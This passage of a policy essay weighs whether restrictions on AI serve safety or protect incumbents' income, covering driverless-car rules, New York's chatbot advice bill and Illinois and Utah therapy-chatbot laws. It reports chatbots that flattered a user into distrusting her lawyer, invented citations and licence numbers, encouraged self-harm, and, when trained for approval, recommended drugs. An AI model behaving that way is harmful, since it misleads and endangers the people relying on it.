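But professionals may have a good claim to an exemption. Suppose a bill bars chatbots from advising tenants but allows lawyers to use them. A lawyer can often recognise a wrong deadline, and a lawyer who passes it on anyway can be sued or lose the right to practise. These safeguards justify the exemption only if the lawyer checks the answers. A bill written to protect tenants might therefore withdraw the exemption from lawyers who forward a chatbot's advice without reading it.

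The scope of a rule can also show whether its backers fear harm or lost income. Those who fear harm want the rule to apply where mistakes are worst, even if the work there pays little. A bill would instead protect fees if it stopped chatbots from filling in routine divorce forms but let them advise asylum seekers, who can rarely pay much and may be deported after a mistake.

A restriction's scope can't separate the two motives when the activity that poses the danger also provides the incumbents' income, as it often does. According to Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*, an opinion piece against such rules, the Teamsters union backed a Colorado bill that would have let voters decide whether to require human operators in commercial driverless vehicles over 26,000 pounds. Heavy trucks do more damage than cars when they crash, and many Teamsters drive them for a living.

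### What would happen without the rule

Someone who only wants to prevent harm should accept the mildest rule that prevents it, but a milder rule defeats the purpose for someone who wants to keep rivals out. So it's worth checking whether a bill's sponsors considered inspections, compulsory insurance or disclosure and explained why these wouldn't be enough.

Milder rules may still protect some jobs. A California bill described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would regulate the remote staff who assist driverless vehicles, without requiring a person in each one. The staff would need the class of licence required to drive the vehicles they assist, which is plausibly a safety measure. They would also have to be in the United States, which might make them easier to hold accountable but would also protect American jobs.

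Skipping milder options isn't always suspicious. If the first failure could do permanent damage, as Maine feared with imported parasites, trying a weaker rule first risks that damage.

The comparison that a restriction's backers choose is also informative. Comparing a chatbot with a good lawyer favors lawyers. But in the eviction example, 600 of the 1,000 tenants who lose the chatbot get no advice, and anyone worried about tenants has to worry about those 600 as well. Markovich thinks the more relevant question is whether a tool is a meaningful improvement on having no help.

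That comparison can mislead when bad help is worse than none. A tenant whose chatbot gave a later court date than the one printed on the summons could lose the case by not turning up, when without an adviser they might have gone on the right day.

### Who enforces the rule and who gets paid

When enforcers compete with the people they police, as on many licensing boards, they have a reason to go after outsiders first. Competitors have a similar reason to complain about outsiders, so their complaints that a service is cheap are evidence only of competition, while customers' complaints that it hurt them are evidence of harm.

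The exception is work that customers can't judge, such as electrical wiring, where a rival may be the only person who notices a danger. The details of the complaint help here, because an inspector can check a competitor's report of a burnt cable.

One test of a required payment is whether it would still make sense if the danger disappeared. In 2026 Minneapolis considered requiring a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi. Council member Jamal Osman supported the rule because local drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides is "going back to Silicon Valley" (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). His argument would be just as strong if Waymo's cars never crashed.

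On the other hand, the fact that someone earns money from a rule is weak evidence against it, because protection nearly always costs money that somebody earns. Lifeguards, for example, are paid to watch a pool even when nobody is drowning.

### Whether backers respond to evidence: driverless vehicles

As crashes become rarer, support for a rule should weaken among backers who fear crashes, but those who fear losing work have no such reason to change their minds. American drivers' unions have cited both crashes and job losses as reasons to require a human operator in driverless vehicles, and researchers have published a good deal of crash data.

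In November 2023 the Teamsters (2023) called driverless vehicles "a direct threat to public safety". They had good reason to distrust the industry. The month before, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident.

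The evidence then improved quickly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews the main studies. In 2024 Waymo's researchers reported that the company's cars, in 7.1 million miles without a human driver, had an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. A follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found large reductions in several types of crash. In its 2026 agenda, the transit union dismissed the companies' evidence as "bought-and-paid-for studies" and complained that the companies concealed their safety data.

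Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, answered part of that objection in July. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Driverless car companies have to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them.

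Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower overall and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries. The overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

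The study isn't completely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and quotes an IIHS executive on its website under the heading "Safety Research Partners". But federal law requires the crash reports, and other researchers can read them. Waymo reports 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

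The Teamsters' position hasn't visibly changed. In December 2025, when California proposed revised rules for driverless trucks, the union's legislative director there said "our position remains the same" and that the union opposed both deploying and testing the technology on public roads (Hoodline, 2025). In March, the Teamsters in Illinois called the vehicles "untested and dangerous" (Teamsters, 2026). Opposing tests is hard to reconcile with objecting that the vehicles are untested, although the California union did back a bill that would have allowed driverless trucks with an operator on board. In May, a spokesperson promised to block any "dangerous" bill that didn't require human operators (Williams, 2026, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*). By then, unions had blocked bills favourable to the industry in at least eight states.

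In August, a month after the IIHS study, the Teamsters (2026) cited "mounting concern over the safety of driverless vehicles". They also cited a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles, but the poll isn't evidence about crashes.

This counts against the view that fear of crashes explains the unions' position on driverless taxis in the cities studied. It doesn't show that the unions are insincere, since people in their situation would tend to find the company's evidence unconvincing. There are also three good reasons not to treat the crash data as conclusive.

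The data don't cover trucks. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where trucks do much of their driving, and Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. The four cities also have milder winters than Minnesota. So someone could accept every number above and still want an operator in a 40-ton truck.

The transit union also wants companies to disclose their safety data in full, as does the IIHS. The IIHS says companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, or whether a human was in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the others don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Full disclosure is the union's most persuasive demand, and it wouldn't protect any driver's job by itself.

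Finally, some restrictions are defended as protecting jobs, and crash data can't rebut that argument. The Teamsters are suing to overturn the rules California adopted in April 2026, which allow heavy driverless trucks under stricter oversight. They say in their complaint that the trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in the state, according to the Missoula Current. In Minneapolis, supporters of the human monitor rule were also open about wanting to protect drivers' jobs. The council passed the rule, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it as a back-door ban, and an override attempt got seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

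A city may decide that drivers' incomes are worth protecting, but it should compare requiring a human monitor with other ways to protect them. It could tax driverless rides and pay the money to drivers who lose work, and passengers could still choose the car that crashes less. The safety benefit of a monitor is uncertain. The IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars get tired from the monotony and tend to trust the technology too much. The most direct test would compare crash rates with and without a monitor, which would require companies to report mileage for each.

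A change of position can also mislead. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs after the science improved, but also after the replacements became a better business. A commitment made in advance is a stronger sign of a genuine safety motive. For example, a union could name the crash rate at which it would accept driverless cars, and Waymo could name the rate at which it would bring back human drivers.

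### Two bills on chest X-rays

Suppose a state's hospitals take 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and 1,000 of them show a serious disease. Radiologists miss 100 of the 1,000. An AI product misses 60 and raises no more false alarms than they do. Ten small hospitals have no radiologist at night, so X-rays taken then wait until morning.

The legislature is considering two bills. The radiologists' bill says that only a radiologist may read a chest X-ray. The miss-rate bill allows any reader, human or machine, that misses no more than 12 percent of the diseased X-rays in a test. (It would also need a limit on false alarms, because a reader that called every X-ray diseased would miss nothing.)

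| Question | Radiologists' bill | Miss-rate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard? | No | Yes |
| Can AI qualify by a test? | No | Yes |
| Same error standard for humans? | No, radiologists face no limit | Yes |
| Incumbents exempt? | In effect, since they all comply already | No, and some may fail |
| Scope follows severity? | No, it covers routine checks and emergencies alike | Partly, but it treats all serious diseases alike |
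| Milder alternatives considered? | No | Yes, this is one |
| Compared with real help? | No, it ignores hospitals without a radiologist at night | Partly, but it bars a reader just over the limit even there |
| Who enforces and complains? | A board of radiologists, acting on members' complaints | The health department, using test results |
| Where does the money go? | To radiologists, in reading fees | To whoever passes, which favours AI companies that can afford the test |
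| Do backers respond to evidence? | Not known yet | Not known yet |

The radiologists' bill does badly on every question that anyone can answer so far. If all the hospitals would otherwise switch to the AI product, the bill also leads to 40 more missed diagnoses a year. The miss-rate bill does much better, though AI companies would have their own reasons to support it.

In another version of this example, the only difference is that the AI fails in ways that no available test detects. It still misses 6 percent of diseased X-rays in the test. But in a fifth of real cases, an unknown feature of the image confuses it, and it misses half of those. Its true miss rate is then 0.8 × 6 percent + 0.2 × 50 percent, or 14.8 percent. If it replaced the radiologists, it would miss 148 cases a year where they would have missed 100.

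The AI would still pass the test, so the miss-rate bill would now make patients worse off. The radiologists' bill looks much better than before, even though its text is the same, because its lack of a performance standard no longer counts against it when there is no way to measure the AI's performance.

But the new fact doesn't justify the whole bill. An AI that catches about 85 percent of serious disease could still be useful at a hospital with no radiologist at night, if a radiologist rereads the X-rays in the morning. The radiologists' bill would be better with an exception for those hospitals.

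Opponents of AI can always claim that it fails in ways no test detects, so they should have to support the claim. Somebody must have learned about the failures somehow, perhaps because patients whom the AI had cleared turned out to have cancer. In that case, following up patients is itself a test, though it is slow and the first patients bear the risk. A less restrictive alternative to a ban would be for a few hospitals to try the AI while radiologists reread a random sample of its X-rays, and to withdraw it if it missed too much. Such a trial is not an alternative when the first undetected failure could hurt a great many people at once.

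### Which features weigh most

Several of the bad answers overlap, so adding them up would overstate the evidence against a rule. A rule that reserves work for radiologists automatically gives AI no test to pass, and it usually sets no error limit for humans either. Suppose provider restrictions are three times as common among rent-creating rules as among protective ones. If a rule starts with an even chance of being protective, finding a provider restriction lowers that chance to 25 percent by Bayes' formula. Counting the three overlapping answers as independent, equally strong evidence would lower it to less than 4 percent.

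Nobody seems to have measured how common these features are in a large sample of AI bills, so any weights assigned to them are a matter of judgment. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how strongly AI policies emphasise goals such as safety, national security and competition, but they didn't try to measure whether the policies work. They argue that every such framework involves value choices about what to measure and how to weigh it, and that these choices should at least be visible.

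The most informative feature of a restriction is probably whether a safe AI product could qualify under it. Incumbents who accept a fair test give up the rent that a ban would have brought them, so their support is close to a statement against interest. If they refuse one, judging their motives depends heavily on how well they can explain why no test would work. Accepting the same error standard for themselves also goes against their interest, because some of them might fail it.

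The comparison with real help is less useful as evidence of motive, but it matters a great deal in judging whether the rule does any good. Whether backers respond to evidence matters most when a rule will be hard to repeal, because the same people will probably be defending it in ten years. Where the money goes deserves the least weight of these features.

No single feature is decisive. The radiologists' bill fails the most informative question but could still be the right law for most hospitals if every test misses the AI's failures. Where someone can measure the harm directly, the result should count for more than all ten features together.

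## Restrictions on AI in law

New York's chatbot bill was originally similar to the radiologists' bill in the last example. Its sponsors then rewrote it heavily, which changed the answers to most of the ten questions. The bill builds on much older rules against unauthorized practice, which means doing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

### Who may give legal advice

In most of the United States, people may represent themselves in court, and anyone may publish general information about the law, but only a lawyer may advise someone else on their case. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) describes definitions of unauthorized practice and enforcement that vary from state to state, with state bar associations and state supreme courts traditionally taking the lead. In New York, the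 attorney general can enforce the rules.

Both protecting clients and competition appear in the history of these rules. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that until the mid-1800s many states let almost anyone practise law. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court explained that the licence protected clients against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, companies began to do legal paperwork without lawyers, which gave lawyers much stronger competition. Illinois banned companies from providing legal services in 1917.

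There is less evidence of harm from unlicensed legal advice than one would expect from such strict rules. In a survey of state enforcers published in 2014, the legal scholars Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca found that complaints often came from lawyers and that enforcers could seldom point to serious harm to the public. However, the survey predates chatbots, and clients who get bad legal advice may never find out. Utah has since let approved companies offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, on condition that they report complaints. Its regulator has recorded few complaints of harm relative to the number of services provided. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, but lawyers still do most of the work in those firms, so its reform is a weaker test of unlicensed advice.

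### Invented cases and a reopened settlement

Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. The share has risen every year since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of these filings cite cases that don't exist. According to the National Center for State Courts, a Colorado appeals court let one such litigant off with a warning that it might punish the next, and another ordered a litigant to confirm in every future filing that he had checked his citations. Lawyers make the same mistake. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. So courts can already punish people who file false citations, whether or not they have a licence, without stopping a tenant from asking a chatbot about an eviction notice.

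The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a harm that is harder to deal with. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her attorney about reopening the case, and he reminded her that she had signed away that right. According to the insurer, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it answered yes. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

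Kalish mentions only one fabricated citation among these filings. A chatbot that never made up a case could have cost the insurer nearly as much, because most of the expense presumably came from answering so many filings.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Nippon Life's suit, arguing that responsibility lies with people who misuse ChatGPT and that software can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. It also called ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice". Nippon Life replied that a company is responsible for its tools. The case was still pending in October.

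Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute instead compares chatbots to libraries, which nobody would ask to remove their law books. Neither comparison fits very well. Dela Torre could not have learned from a law book that her own lawyer was deceiving her. But a chatbot, unlike a friend, can answer millions of people at any hour, so stopping it from answering takes help away from far more people.

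### The original New York bill

The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) shows that in March 2025 an Assembly member proposed to stop chatbots from giving medical or psychological advice, or any other advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give under the state's Education Law. This earliest draft did not cover lawyers, who are licensed under a different law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez included them in S7263, which she introduced a month later. The drafts alone can't show who wanted that change.

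*New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025) proposed to bar a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unauthorized practice if a person gave it. Besides law, the bill covered medicine, dentistry, nursing, psychology, social work and several other health professions, along with veterinary medicine, engineering and architecture. It did not cover accountants, who also need a licence. Anyone could sue for the actual damages they suffered, even if the proprietor had given a disclaimer, and could also recover legal fees if the violation was willful.

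The proprietor was whoever ran the chatbot. OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT, but a bank that licensed OpenAI's model for its own chatbot would have been liable instead of OpenAI.

Gonzalez has given two different reasons for the bill. The official justification cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. Its aim, quoted in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), is that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". But in March 2026 Gonzalez described a much narrower rule. She pointed to chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers, and said people could still get general advice from a chatbot as long as it didn't pose as a licensed professional. The bill's text then had no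 such limit.

Stopping false licence numbers requires only a protected title, while reserving professional advice for humans requires a provider restriction.

Critics have also used a remark about jobs against Gonzalez, but it is poor evidence that S7263 was meant to protect anyone's job. Reason quotes her as wanting to "protect the workforce from their companies' use of AI". The phrase comes from the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), which announced a whole package of bills. The same sentence lists holding chatbots accountable as a separate aim, which better describes S7263. The package also included a bill about AI's effects on employment. The president of the state's main union federation, whom Reason also quotes, thanked the sponsors for a different bill, on automated decisions by government agencies.

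### The bar committee and the bill's opponents

In January 2026 a committee of the New York State Bar Association, speaking for itself and not the whole association, supported the bill. Its memo reads less like a demand for protection than the memo's title suggests. The committee had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once, and warned that this could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It urged legislators to start with the areas where "public health, safety, or constitutional rights" were most directly at stake, as other states had done with mental health.

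Lawyers who mainly wanted to protect their fees would have had no reason to suggest that other professions might come first. But the suggestion is only slightly against their interest, because "constitutional rights" could easily include criminal defence or even evictions, and the committee didn't make its support for the bill conditional on any change. It also proposed a wider definition of "chatbot". The memo doesn't mention people who can't afford a lawyer.

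The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* set out the main case against the original text. The council, an employers' group, supported the aim of stopping impersonation but objected that operators could be liable even if their chatbots disclosed that they were AI and never claimed a licence. It asked for the bill to ban only impersonation and to protect operators whose chatbots identify themselves as AI and refer users to a professional for definitive advice.

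The council also wanted an exemption for AI used by licensed professionals or under their direct supervision, because a doctor's note-taking software might otherwise break the law. If added to the original text, the exemption would have let a lawyer use a chatbot to read an eviction notice and charge $100 for the answer, while the tenant couldn't get the same answer directly for $20. Incumbents have an obvious reason to want such an exemption, but the bar committee didn't ask for one.

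The opponents also had money at stake. According to *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026), they included the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies. Oliver Roberts, who wrote the critical commentary in Bloomberg Government, runs Wickard.ai and helps lead a law firm's AI practice. His prediction that the original bill could be "a windfall for lawyers" may well be right, but his own interest is about as strong as the lawyers'.

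### The amended bill

On May 26, 2026 the Senate replaced the bill's central rule. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to "impersonate" a licensed practitioner, real or fictitious, in a way that would be illegal for a person. The list of professions hardly changed. Several other things did:

- Users lost the right to sue. The attorney general enforces the rule instead, and can ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day.
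- The attorney general must run a website where members of the public can complain.
- Operators aren't liable if a user deliberately gets around their safeguards to make the chatbot impersonate someone.

The amended bill includes the impersonation test the Business Council wanted, but neither of the protections it sought for operators and licensed users. The bill also keeps the rule on disclaimers, which originally made operators liable for advice even from chatbots that didn't claim to be lawyers. The rule now stops operators from using a notice elsewhere on the page to excuse a chatbot that does claim to be one.

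LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, the day the legislative session ended, without a vote of the full Senate. Unless legislators return to it before the end of the year, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In October, the state enacted another of Gonzalez's bills, which restricts chatbot behavior with children, such as pretending to have feelings for them, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

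### The ten questions applied

| Question | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard? | No, though operators pay only for actual damage | No, it protects a title |
| Can AI qualify by a test? | No | It doesn't need to, if it claims no licence |
| Same error standard for humans? | No, lawyers usually pay only for careless mistakes | It sets no error standard, but bans impersonation for both |
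| Incumbents exempt? | Yes for their own advice, unclear for their AI tools | No exemption needed, since they really are licensed |
| Scope follows severity? | No, it treats architects like surgeons | No, but false claims of a licence mislead people in any profession |
| Milder alternatives considered? | Not in the sponsor's stated reasons | Yes, this is one |
| Compared with real help? | No | Mostly beside the point, since advice stays legal |
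| Who enforces and complains? | Anyone who suffers damage | The attorney general, with complaints from the public |
| Where does the money go? | To people who sue, and probably to professionals in extra fees | To the state, in penalties |
| Do backers respond to evidence? | They narrowed the bill after criticism | Not known yet |

The original bill was less of a ban than these answers make it look. Suppose again that an eviction chatbot charges $20 an answer, that each mistake costs a tenant $10,000, and that every victim sues and wins. A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong would owe an average of $100 per answer. It would have to charge $120 and would lose its customers to lawyers who charge $100. A chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong would owe an average of only $10 per answer and could charge $30. On these figures, the bill would have driven out only the less accurate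 chatbot, much as a performance standard would.

But this works only if lawsuits are cheap and the law is clear. Operators would also have to defend themselves against lawsuits they end up winning, and they couldn't know in advance which answers a court would consider "substantive". An operator that answers for free can't add $10 to the price, so it would have a strong reason to refuse legal questions altogether.

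The amendment is fairly good evidence about Gonzalez's motives. A sponsor who mainly wanted to protect lawyers' fees would gain little from a bill that lets a chatbot read eviction notices as long as it doesn't claim to be a lawyer. She may have had little choice about some of the changes. Legislators often drop the right to sue from AI bills because the tech industry fights it hard, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*. Still, the new rule is close to the one she had described in March.

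The amended bill also protects tenants from much less. It does nothing about a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong without claiming to be a lawyer. Even when a chatbot invents a licence number, the attorney general may struggle to show that the operator knowingly permitted it, at least until somebody complains. I think the amended bill is better than the original, but mainly because it would do less damage.

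### Consumer law instead of licensing

General consumer law offers another way to deal with bad legal software. DoNotPay, which generated legal documents for consumers, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving customers about what its service could do, and said it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled in 2024, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

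The FTC lets a company claim that its product matches a lawyer if the company can support the claim. An accurate product can therefore stay on the market and advertise its accuracy, which no unauthorized-practice rule would allow. The FTC also doesn't compete with the companies it investigates.

Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* also describes actions against DoNotPay by a competitor and a customer. An Illinois law firm sued it for unauthorized practice, but a court dismissed the case for lack of standing, because the firm had not suffered a sufficient injury of its own to sue over. A customer in California complained that some of the documents he had paid for were unusable, and the company settled with him. The customer's complaint is much better evidence of harm than the firm's lawsuit.

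The main weakness of the FTC's approach is that it depends on what a company promises. If an operator warns users not to rely on its chatbot for legal advice, the FTC has no claim to disprove, however bad the advice is. The FTC also usually acts after customers have paid for the product, and some may have lost a case by then.

### People who would otherwise have no help

The most common argument against these restrictions is that most people who ask a chatbot for legal help have no lawyer. At least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, according to the National Center for State Courts. In some debt collection courts, up to 95 percent of cases end in default judgments, typically because the person being sued never responds.

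The Marginal Revolution blog post *Claude on NY's Senate Bill S7263* makes the argument through answers from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The bill would make Anthropic liable for what Claude tells New Yorkers, so Claude isn't a disinterested source either, but the argument is correct for many tenants.

New York's rules against practicing law without a license already keep some free human help from people who need it. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to help people fill in the one-page form for answering a debt collection suit. It sued in 2022 to stop the attorney general from enforcing the rules against the volunteers, and at first it won. The district court treated the rules as a restriction on speech that needed the strictest kind of justification.

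In September 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Upsolve v. James* that a more lenient test applied, under which a state must show that its rule serves an important aim without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 without giving a reason, so it did not decide whether the rules are constitutional. The district court dismissed the suit the same month. Upsolve plans to appeal, but for now its volunteers can't give this advice.

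Rent-seeking doesn't explain this outcome very well. The volunteers would have worked for free, mostly for people who weren't going to hire a lawyer, so lawyers who defend debtors had few fees to lose. Debt collectors, though, benefit whenever someone fails to answer a suit. It seems more likely that a broad rule, written long before Upsolve existed, unintentionally covered its service.

The bar's best reply is that bad help can be worse than none, and that lawyers can supervise unlicensed people instead of excluding them. South Carolina's supreme court has accepted a version of this. In 2024 it let the state's NAACP, a civil rights group, train volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. The volunteers take a course and tests, and lawyers periodically review their work. The approval lasts three years, and the NAACP agreed to share data on the program's successes and failures. In Upsolve's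 case, the appeals court pointed out that the plan had no lawyers supervising the volunteers.

If Nippon Life's account is true, Dela Torre's case also supports the bar's reply. She already had a lawyer, whose advice was apparently right, and the chatbot helped persuade her to ignore it. Comparing chatbots only with having no help would miss cases like hers.

Lawyers can't review every answer that a chatbot gives to millions of people, but they could check a random sample and publish the error rate. The National Center for State Courts proposes something similar, a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies offer AI legal services under supervision while the regulator collects data. The center would also consider letting anyone give legal help outside court as long as they don't call themselves a lawyer, which is close to what the amended New York bill would do for chatbots. But it noted in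 2025 that few legal AI tools had been rigorously studied, and that many had launched with little evidence that they were accurate or left their users better off.

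## Restrictions on AI in medicine and psychotherapy

The case for restricting AI is stronger in health care than in most legal work. An expert can usually check a chatbot's answer about a court deadline against the statute, but it is much harder to check whether a chatbot said the right thing to someone who wants to die, and the wrong thing can do permanent harm. Several states have gone further than New York by banning AI therapy altogether. Researchers have also evaluated AI's medical advice more thoroughly than its legal advice.

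### The Illinois therapy law

Illinois banned AI therapy on August 1, 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. The state's licensing department investigates violations and can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each.

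The act also limits what therapists may do with AI. They can use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they can't let it talk with clients about their problems, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session.

Illinois exempts religious counseling and peer support, which is encouragement and guidance from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction. A recovering alcoholic with no training may therefore guide another alcoholic through a bad week, but a chatbot has no such exemption. The peer support exemption shows that Illinois doesn't consider all unlicensed emotional support too dangerous to allow. There may still be good reasons to treat chatbots differently, since a peer supporter has relevant experience and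 talks to only a few people.

The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Read literally, the act would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators can't have intended. They more likely meant to exempt physicians from the limits on therapists' use of AI.

It's less clear how the ban applies to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a law firm's briefing, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, Silverboard and Santana (2025) read it as covering any autonomous chatbot that recommends ways to treat or improve a mental health condition. But the act also exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't "purport to offer therapy", and the operator of a general chatbot could argue that this exemption covers its product. If courts agreed, the act would ban companies from offering a chatbot built and tested to treat depression,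 but let them offer an untested general chatbot that people use for the same purpose.

### The social workers' campaign

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) was the main group behind the law. When the state senate passed the bill 56–0, the chapter called it its own initiative (NASW-IL, 2025). It described the governor's signature as, among other things, "a win for our profession" (NASW-IL, 2025). The state's licensing department, IDFPR, also credited the association. In its press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the department said the law would protect patients while "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers.

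Few backers of safety rules mention jobs so openly. But a press officer listing every benefit of a law isn't explaining why legislators voted for it. Social workers can also sincerely want to protect both their clients and their profession.

A part of the law that isn't about AI is better evidence of rent-seeking. According to NASW-IL, people could previously offer similar services without a licence if they avoided protected titles such as "counselor", and the law closes this loophole. A life coach who gives therapeutic advice now needs a licence, so a bill that legislators debated as a response to chatbots also restricts human competitors. NASW-IL's *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, an appeal to members, justified this by pointing to clinicians who keep offering therapy after losing their licences. Those clinicians may well be dangerous, but Illinois could have banned them from practising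 without excluding life coaches.

The backers' examples of harm from AI don't fit the law very well either. The appeal mentions a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and a user whom Google's Gemini told to "please die". The boy had been using a role-playing app, and Gemini is a general assistant. The department's press release cites a therapist chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. That chatbot came from an experiment in which researchers tested whether training models to win users' approval made them manipulative. The alarming result is a reason to worry about any chatbot trained that way, whether or not its operator calls it a therapist.

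On the other hand, the association accepted a restriction that costs some of its members money. If Illinois let chatbots talk to clients under a therapist's supervision, one therapist might serve hundreds of people and earn more. But the restriction also protects other therapists' income, because supervised chatbots would take clients from every therapist who didn't use them. The support of the American Civil Liberties Union's Illinois branch, which the association thanked, is stronger evidence of a safety motive, since civil liberties lawyers don't compete with chatbots for clients.

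### Utah's disclosure law

Utah passed a very different law the same year. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) let companies offer mental health chatbots to the public if they follow certain rules. The chatbot must disclose that it isn't human before a new user can start, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever someone asks. The company may not sell what users tell the chatbot or use it to target ads at them. Utah's consumer protection division enforces these rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

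The law also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of violating its professional licensing law. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy with the state's professional licensing division and followed it. Licensed therapists must take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and the company must have a way to respond immediately when a user is in physical danger. The company must also test the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure it poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist.

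| Question | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard? | No | Yes, but only as part of a defence |
| Can AI qualify by a test? | No | In effect, though the company runs the test |
| Same error standard for humans? | No, therapists face no error limit | Roughly, since therapists set the benchmark |
| Incumbents exempt? | Partly, therapists may use AI but not let it treat clients | No exemption needed, since the rules are for chatbots |
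| Scope follows severity? | No, it treats mild stress like suicidal despair | Partly, with extra safeguards for emergencies |
| Milder alternatives considered? | Not in the act or the state's press release | Yes, this is one |
| Compared with real help? | No, only with licensed therapists | No, also with licensed therapists |
| Who enforces and complains? | The licensing department, which helped to write the law | The consumer protection division, and users can report harm to the company |
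| Where does the money go? | To the department in penalties, and probably to therapists in fees | To a consumer education fund, and to therapists who review chatbots |
| Do backers respond to evidence? | Not known yet | Not known yet |

Illinois does worse on most of these questions, including the most informative one, whether a safe product could qualify. A ban can still be right if no reliable test exists, and in 2025 there was no agreed way to test a therapy chatbot. In that case the state should want somebody to develop a test, but the Illinois act has no exception for clinical trials, so a researcher who gave a chatbot to patients there would risk a penalty.

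Utah's standard is weaker than it sounds. The company can audit itself, and the law doesn't require the state to check the results. Nobody has measured the risk of ordinary therapy well enough to know whether a chatbot exceeds it. Telling users they are talking to a machine doesn't help those who already know this and trust it anyway. An independent test with published results would fix the self-auditing problem without banning anything.

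### Seven states and a veto

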